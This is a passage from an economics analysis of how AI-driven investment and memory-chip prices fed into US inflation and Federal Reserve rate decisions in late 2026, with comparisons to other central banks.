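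Kevin Warsh had also changed his position. In mid-October, at the International Monetary Fund's meetings in Thailand, he called AI investment a shock to both prices and demand. On 28 October he said it was the Fed's job to stop changes in relative prices from spreading to the rest of the economy, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). He had just mentioned higher energy prices, but the description also fits memory-chip prices.

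Wage growth gave little sign that the economy was overheating. A widespread shortage of workers should have made pay rise faster, but annual growth in average hourly earnings slowed from 3.5% in June to 3.1% in August. Most participants in October thought wage growth was broadly consistent with 2% inflation.

Waller noted that core inflation had run at an annual rate of about 3.5% over the latest three months. Subtracting all of Goldman's 0.45 points still leaves about 3%, so more expensive electronics and software cannot fully explain the inflation. By the autumn, inflation had spread well beyond the products that AI companies buy, but there was no proof that AI had caused the spread. Tariffs and oil had also been raising firms' costs.

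### When new chip factories could help

Levin reports that Micron, an American memory maker, and SK Hynix of Korea are among the companies with new factories due in 2027 and 2028. A slowdown in AI spending could bring relief sooner by freeing wafers for ordinary memory. But if AI companies buy whatever the new factories produce, phone and laptop makers will gain little. Barbarino and colleagues suggest that because supply responds slowly, the rise in memory prices could last as long as AI demand for components.

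Inflation can fall before the factories open, because prices only have to rise more slowly, as Goldman expects them to in 2027.

Prices could later fall. Suppose a laptop's price rises from $1,000 to $1,100 in 2026, then falls 9%, back to $1,000, in 2028 as new supply arrives. If similar products make up 1% of the index, that would lower inflation by almost 0.1 percentage points. A central bank might mistake the effect of a memory shortage ending for the productivity gains it expected from AI.

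## August to December 2026: What central banks did next

The Federal Reserve left its policy rate unchanged the day after the BIS economists published their warning. It raised the rate by a quarter of a percentage point in September and held it again in October. In early December, markets expected another rise within days. Officials mainly cited energy prices and stubborn inflation. The FOMC did not mention AI in its July statement, but by October many of its participants were blaming AI for some of the inflation. AI shares fell in November, which gave officials a reason to hesitate about raising rates again.

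| FOMC meeting | Decision | Vote | Main reason given | What officials said about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28–29 July | Hold at 3.5–3.75% | 9–3 | More data would make inflation easier to judge | They disagreed about how widely it raised prices |
| 15–16 September | Rise to 3.75–4% | Unanimous | Inflation had not clearly improved | Staff listed it as a cause of inflation, with tariffs and energy |
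| 27–28 October | Hold at 3.75–4% | 10–2 | More data would help again | Many said it was raising the prices of technology goods |

### A divided hold in July

In its July statement, the FOMC attributed inflation partly to "supply shocks" in certain sectors and gave energy as its only example. It also called productivity growth and capital investment "strong" but did not mention AI. These two facts have opposite implications for the policy rate.

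Three members wanted to raise the rate by a quarter of a point immediately: Beth Hammack of the Cleveland Fed, Neel Kashkari of the Minneapolis Fed and Lorie Logan of the Dallas Fed. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, the participants who favoured a rise thought price pressures were broad. A few of them argued that acting early could prevent a steeper and more damaging series of increases later. Most participants preferred to wait for the data due before September.

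The delay could do little direct harm, since a quarter of a point for seven weeks changes a borrower's interest bill by about 0.03% of the loan. Investors had also done some of the tightening in advance. Yields on US government bonds had risen by 0.25 to 0.3 percentage points since the June meeting, and market prices fully reflected a rate rise by September. The dissenters' case was stronger as a warning against repeated delay, because a committee that keeps waiting for one more month of data can end up raising rates far too late.

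Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, suggested at the same meeting that the FOMC could meet six times a year instead of eight, so that more information would accumulate between decisions. The committee made no decision on this, and the 2026 schedule did not change. Fewer meetings would help a central bank tell a boom in demand from a rise in supply, but would also make it slower to act once it had reached a conclusion. Four quarter-point rises at consecutive meetings take about four and a half months from first to last under the current schedule, and would take six months under Warsh's.

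Several participants were already discussing the possibility that AI would disappoint investors and that lower share prices would then reduce consumer spending. A few pointed out that AI companies were borrowing more of the money they invested, some of it from regional banks and nonbank lenders.

### Warsh at Jackson Hole

Warsh spoke on 28 August at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. In *Keynote remarks by Chairman Warsh*, Warsh (2026) said it was his 100th day. He said AI might prove "a hinge point in history" and praised the strength of the economy, but hinted at higher rates, according to Russo (2026), in *Warsh Hails Economic Strength, Hints at Possible Rate Hikes*. He said the committee would "have work to do" unless the Fed was confident that underlying inflation was moving towards its goal "clearly and at sufficient speed".

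Before he became chairman, Warsh had argued that AI would allow lower rates. He could still believe this and favour a rise in September, because the productivity gains might arrive years after the spending. Levin called Warsh's view of AI a long-run bet and noted that AI was adding to inflation in the meantime. Irwin (2026), in *Why Fed chief Kevin Warsh turned to Central Banking 101*, pointed out that a rise would increase borrowing costs for Americans and risk a quarrel with President Trump, who had appointed Warsh and wanted rate cuts.

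Warsh argued that oil and tariffs could not explain all of the inflation, because 54% of the 199 components of the PCE price index had risen by more than 3% over the previous year. If a few products such as petrol and laptops had caused the inflation, most other prices should have been rising more slowly. The count supports his claim that inflation was broad, though it gives a rarely bought item as much weight as rent.

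The breadth of inflation is less informative about its cause. Firms of every kind buy fuel, imported parts and electricity, so higher costs can spread widely even when total demand is not excessive. AI could have contributed to broad inflation through overall spending or through firms' costs, and counting components does not show which.

### The September rise

On 16 September the FOMC unanimously raised its policy rate to between 3.75% and 4%, its first increase since 2023. Warsh said the summer's figures had not persuaded him that underlying trends had "meaningfully improved". Irwin (2026), in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*, attributes the decision to years of inflation above target and to the surge in energy prices that followed the war with Iran. Since Jackson Hole, energy prices had climbed further and a trade war with Canada had escalated. Irwin does not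 list AI among the reasons, although Fed staff told the meeting that the AI buildout was one cause of higher inflation.

The Trump administration opposed the rate rise. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike*, its officials argued that AI investment would let the economy meet more demand and that productivity gains would bring inflation down. Roytburg replied that the AI buildout was, for now, driving up the price of the equipment it needed.

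The administration also pointed out that core consumer prices had risen at an annual rate of only 1.6% over three months, though that is a short time for judging a trend. Assuming a natural rate of 1% and no output gap, the Taylor rule prescribes a policy rate of 2.4% when inflation is 1.6%, and 4.8% when it is 3.2%, the Fed staff's estimate of core PCE inflation over the year to August. The choice of price index and period therefore mattered far more than any plausible estimate of AI's productivity gains to date.

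Even after the rise, the midpoint of the Fed's range was 0.9 points below the rule's 4.8%. With current inflation, the rule would have matched the Fed's lower rate only if the economy had about 1.9% of undetected slack. In June, the figure was 2.7%.

Officials had a different reason for the September plan. They expected inflation to fall, with median projections of 3.7% for 2026 and 2.3% for 2027. If inflation is 2.3%, the rule prescribes a policy rate of about 3.5%, so the 4.1% that the median official expected at the end of both years would be slightly tight. If inflation in 2027 turned out to be 3.3% instead, the rule would prescribe almost 5%, and 4.1% would be much too low. The plan therefore depended on the forecast that inflation would fall sharply in a year, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

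Twelve of 18 officials expected one more increase in 2026, and four expected two. Their estimates of the long-run neutral policy rate barely moved, and seven officials still put it at about 3%, or 1% after subtracting the inflation goal. As a group, they had raised their estimates little to account for the lasting effect that vice chair Philip Jefferson and others thought AI might have on the natural rate. But a boom that raises the natural rate for only a few years would not show up in a long-run estimate, and it could still make a policy rate of 4% less restrictive than it looks.

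### October: waiting again

In mid-October Warsh said that AI would eventually create wealth but that the path might be "very bumpy", and he promised to contain inflation, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). Two weeks later the FOMC kept its policy rate at 3.75% to 4%.

Hammack again voted for a quarter-point rise, and governor Lisa Cook joined her. According to Gioino (2026), in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, a governor and a regional president had not dissented on the same side since 1992. Earlier in the year Cook had said AI investment might have raised the neutral rate, which would make any given policy rate looser than it seemed. That view is consistent with her vote, but the FOMC's statement records only that she preferred a rise.

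The committee described growth as "strong", an upgrade from "solid" in September, and said that more information would help it choose a rate. Warsh told reporters that the "monetary medicine" was starting to work but that officials had reached no firm conclusions. *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* (Irwin, 2026) reported that Fed officials were in no hurry and preferred to move gradually with more data. The BIS economists had recommended almost exactly this approach in July.

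Critics thought the advice was a poor fit for the situation. Consumer prices had risen 3.7% over the year to September. Laura Ullrich, an economist at the job site Indeed who used to work at the Richmond Fed, told Gioino that the inflation data had got worse since the previous meeting. Her colleague Aubrey Woessner found the decision hard to reconcile with the Fed's repeated promise to restore price stability. They objected that the public might stop trusting that promise, though in October this was still only a risk. Ullrich said inflation expectations had been creeping up but had stayed remarkably stable.

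The minutes, published three weeks later, pointed more firmly to higher rates than the decision had. Lichtenberg reports that "almost all" officials thought further increases would probably be appropriate. AI was now among the reasons for higher rates, though fewer officials cited it than energy. The "vast majority" said high energy prices were still feeding inflation, while "many" said the same of AI demand and technology goods.

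### Waller and the half-point rise

In November Fed governor Christopher Waller said he was leaning towards a quarter-point increase in December. But he thought the committee should consider half a point if inflation was high, because a quarter point "would put our credibility at risk". Analysts at Bank of America also thought the Fed seemed to be falling behind on inflation.

The case for a larger step does not depend on AI. In May Waller had doubted that people spend much of their expected AI income in advance, so he had less reason than some colleagues to worry about an AI-driven consumption boom. He worried instead about how long inflation would last once firms and workers got used to it, and that kind of uncertainty favours a larger step.

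An extra quarter of a point would do little to inflation through borrowing costs alone. Any effect would come mainly from convincing people that the Fed was serious about inflation. But the increase could also surprise investors. If American shares react as the Bank of England estimates British ones do, an unexpected quarter of a point would lower them by 1% to 2.5%. That would be a modest fall in a calm market, but investors in AI were already nervous.

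### What markets expected in December

The FOMC's last meeting of the year was due on 8 and 9 December. Investors' expectations can be inferred from futures contracts whose value depends on the federal funds rate. In the simplest case, where the only possible outcomes are no change and a quarter-point rise, the calculation is:

probability of a rise = expected change in the rate ÷ 0.25

If futures prices imply an average increase of 0.20 points, the probability is 80%. This is approximate because some investors buy these contracts as insurance and will pay more than the odds justify.

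On the day of the October decision, reported probabilities of a December rise, based on futures, ranged from 78% to 86%. By 18 November traders saw a 96% chance of a quarter-point rise and a 4% chance of a half-point rise. On 4 December the latest figure was 90.9%, and investors had reduced their expectations of further rises in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Markets Retain Next Week’s Fed Hike Bets as 2027 Expectations Ease* (2026).

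Such high odds made it awkward to do anything other than raise rates. Lenders had already built the expected rise into longer-term rates, so a quarter-point increase would change little on the day. A hold would surprise lenders and loosen financial conditions, even with the policy rate unchanged.

### Can interest rates slow AI spending?

Paul Donovan of UBS thought AI demand was "largely beyond the Fed's reach". If he is right and the Fed raises rates partly because of AI, people with mortgages, car loans and credit cards, rather than AI companies, would have to cut back.

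Warsh disagreed, saying in late October that the September rise was already affecting technology investment. Estrada (2026), in *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s warning to AI investors*, reports that Warsh said interest rates "get in the cracks" and did not consider AI spending immune to higher borrowing costs, and that investors were becoming more selective about which projects to finance.

Apart from how profitable AI companies are, there is good reason to expect them to respond less to interest rates than home buyers do. Servers wear out or become obsolete quickly, so most of their annual cost is replacement, and interest is a small part. A house lasts for decades, so interest makes up much more of what a buyer pays each year.

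Suppose a company borrows $100 million for a data centre. The equipment costs $75 million and lasts five years, and the building costs $25 million and lasts 25. The company has to set aside $16 million a year to replace them, and it also has to pay interest. Suppose also that a household borrows $400,000 for 30 years.

| | Data centre | House |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost at 6% interest | $22 million | $28,800 |
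| Annual cost at 7% interest | $23 million | $31,900 |
| Increase | 4.5% | 11% |

The same rise in interest rates increases the home buyer's cost by more than twice as much. The true difference is probably larger, because data centres also have electricity and staff costs and hyperscalers finance much of their investment from earnings. A company that expects to fall behind its rivals if it stops building is unlikely to stop because its costs rise by 4.5%.

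The investment figures also fit Donovan's view better. Long-term interest rates had been rising since June, yet investment in computers surged in the third quarter while housing investment fell. The September rise came two weeks before the quarter ended, so these figures cannot test Warsh's claim about it. But they suggest that expectations of higher rates had not deterred AI companies from investing, which fits the St. Louis Fed's model.

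Warsh may be right about companies at the edge of the boom. A data-centre developer with weak finances and floating-rate loans regularly has to raise new money, and lenders can refuse. But investors can also become selective because they doubt AI's profits or already hold many AI bonds. The extra yield that hyperscalers paid on their bonds had already risen before the July meeting, relative to that of other companies with good credit ratings. It was still high in September, and the manager of the Fed's market operations attributed this to the large volume of new bonds and their long maturities, according to the Fed's minutes. So AI companies were paying more partly because of their own borrowing, and six weeks was too short to tell how much the Fed had added.

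AI companies' borrowing also affected other borrowers. Yields on government bonds with maturities of two to ten years rose by about 0.35 percentage points between the July and September meetings. Expectations of a higher policy rate explained part of the rise, but market commentators also cited competition for capital from AI companies. An investor who buys a hyperscaler's bond has less money left for government bonds, so the government has to offer a higher return to attract other buyers. Mortgage rates tend to rise with government bond yields, so AI borrowing can make mortgages more expensive even when the Fed leaves its policy rate unchanged. If the Fed ignores this effect, it may raise the policy rate further than it needs to.

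Credit conditions were already uneven in July. Fed staff described financing as generally easy for larger businesses but somewhat restrictive for many small firms and households, and mortgage lending for home purchases was depressed.

The Fed may still be able to offset AI demand, but the borrowers who do respond to interest rates would have to cut back by more. If AI spending rises by 1% of GDP regardless of rates, and the spending that does respond, on homes, cars and small firms' equipment, makes up 10% of GDP, that spending would have to fall by 10% to keep total demand unchanged. If 60% of the AI spending goes to imports, it adds only 0.4% of GDP to the pressure on domestic production, and a 4% fall is enough. For a builder or a car dealer, Donovan's "near-recessionary conditions" would be a fair description of a 10% fall, but less so of a 4% fall.

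Local politics may restrain the buildout more directly. In the November elections, voters in 44 places approved measures restricting data centres, according to a consultancy's count that Lichtenberg cites. The governors-elect of Texas and Georgia had also talked about pausing new projects. Such limits would free up electricians and electricity without raising mortgage costs. But they would also reduce the capacity that was supposed to lower prices later, and companies could build elsewhere instead.

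Pablo Hernández de Cos, the head of the BIS, had touched on this problem in his speech of 10 September, six days before the Fed's rise, saying that AI makes the effects of monetary policy less certain. The disagreement between Donovan and Warsh is an example of this uncertainty. Such uncertainty supports smaller steps, whereas Waller's argument supports a larger one. Hernández de Cos also warned about risks to financial stability, which looked more pressing by the end of November.

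### Falling AI shares and the danger of a slump

AI shares and the debt that pays for data centres did badly in November. *What a wobbling stock market means for Fed rate hikes* (Irwin, 2026) discusses whether this was a normal correction after prices had risen too far, or an early sign that the investment boom was ending. The boom had supported growth, household spending and inflation, so its end would weaken all three.

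The strain began before the September rise. Share prices in South Korea and Taiwan had fallen notably before the July meeting because investors worried about the value of chip makers, and private credit funds were facing more withdrawal requests. In September, however, the Fed's market manager noted that higher profits explained all of the year's rise in American share prices, and that shares had become cheaper relative to profits. This makes a simple bubble less likely, but many of those profits come from selling equipment to AI companies and would shrink if the buildout slowed.

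Investors often assume that the Fed will cut rates if markets fall far enough, which they call the "Fed put". Irwin lists 2001, 2007, 2016 and 2019 as years when market turbulence led the Fed towards lower rates. Inflation was below 2% in the two most recent cases, so the Fed could change course with little downside, but in 2026 it was well above that level. Irwin adds that the Fed might have been able to wait for clearer evidence if it had not cut rates three times in 2025 and then held off raising them over the summer.

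By a rough calculation, a suspicion about AI shares did not justify much caution. If a 20% fall in share prices called for a policy rate 0.75 points lower, as estimated earlier, it would cancel three quarter-point rises. But a central bank that sees only a one-in-four chance of such a fall should lower its rate by a quarter of 0.75 points, or about 0.2 points, which is less than one ordinary step. If tighter credit doubled the damage, the reduction would be almost 0.4 points, enough to postpone one rise but not to begin cutting.

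The lag makes the decision harder, because an increase on 9 December 2026 would have its full effect on inflation between June and December 2028. If the boom ended in 2027, the Fed would be restraining an economy that was already weak. The Fed could then cut rates quickly, but the rapid cuts of 2001 did not prevent a recession.

Tim Duy of the advisory firm SGH Macro Advisors thought markets would have to fall "considerably" further to prevent more rate rises in January and March if inflation stayed above target. By early December investors still expected the December rise but fewer of the later ones, which would be a sensible response to a slump that seemed possible but had not begun.

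### The task force on productivity and jobs

The Fed's task force on productivity and jobs, which is due to finish by the end of the year, held a conference at the San Francisco Fed on 16 November. Warsh's speech there focused on the risks of AI and did not mention inflation, although he had predicted a year earlier that AI would hold it down. He may have been keeping to the subject of the conference, so the speech does not show that he had changed his mind. But it contained no new argument for lower rates, and investors were almost certain that rates would rise.

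The FOMC made its first three decisions after the BIS warning without the task force's conclusions, and would probably make its December decision without them too. The official figures are too erratic for the task force to establish by the end of the year whether productivity growth has risen by half a percentage point. The task force could help more by finding ways to measure how firms use AI and whether they are replacing workers or just hiring fewer of them.

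Another task force is looking at the Fed's bond holdings, which Warsh had hoped to reduce, with a lower policy rate to compensate. In July most participants commented on the subject, and many reaffirmed that the policy rate should remain the Fed's main tool. This second route to lower rates remained open but was not obviously gaining support.

### Central banks outside the United States

The European Central Bank also raised its policy rate between late July and mid-September, after an increase in June. It cited continued inflationary pressure from the conflict in the Middle East, according to the Fed's September minutes. AI had little to do with either increase, and Europe had invested less in it than the United States had.

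Goldman Sachs's estimates suggest why AI mattered less in Europe. Under the Taylor rule, the 0.1 points that AI adds to inflation in other advanced economies would raise the policy rate by 0.15 points, less than one ordinary quarter-point step. The American figure of 0.45 points would raise it by almost 0.7 points, or nearly three steps. For the ECB or the Bank of England, misjudging oil could easily matter more than misjudging data centres. European share prices and exports still depend on the American boom, however, so Europe would also suffer if it ended.

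The Bank of Japan put more emphasis on financial markets. In October its deputy governor, Shinichi Uchida, said that the AI boom might have eased financial conditions. When the boom lifts share prices and makes it easier for companies to raise money, the same policy rate stimulates the economy more, so the bank would have to raise its rate to keep policy as tight as before. If the natural rate has also risen, policy is looser still.

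Japan also had a weak yen, which the United States and Japan jointly bought in late July to support it. A weak yen makes imported fuel and AI equipment more expensive in Japan, and a higher policy rate tends to strengthen the currency. The weak yen and easier financial conditions were therefore both arguments for a higher rate, whatever AI eventually did to productivity.

The Bank of Korea was watching what happened to the money chip makers had earned. It has to predict spending that has mostly not happened yet, whereas the Fed has to judge how far AI has already raised spending. Waiting for that spending would mean acting late, but if the Bank of Korea raises rates in advance and chip prices collapse, it will have tightened policy just as the income disappears.

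Singapore, another exporter that has gained from the boom, would make a different kind of error because the Monetary Authority of Singapore does not set a policy rate. It steers the Singapore dollar's exchange rate against a group of other currencies, since the country imports so much of what it consumes. A stronger currency reduces what exporters earn in local money and makes imports cheaper. If imports account for 40% of the cost of what households buy, and importers pass on half of a 2% rise in the currency, consumer prices fall by 0.4%.

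Singapore's exchange-rate policy works well against expensive oil or memory chips, because a stronger currency lowers their price in local money. It is less precise when an AI windfall raises spending on housing or restaurant meals. The authorities still have to decide whether growth comes from a lasting gain in productivity or from a chip boom that may end. If they misjudge this, the currency will rise too quickly or too slowly.
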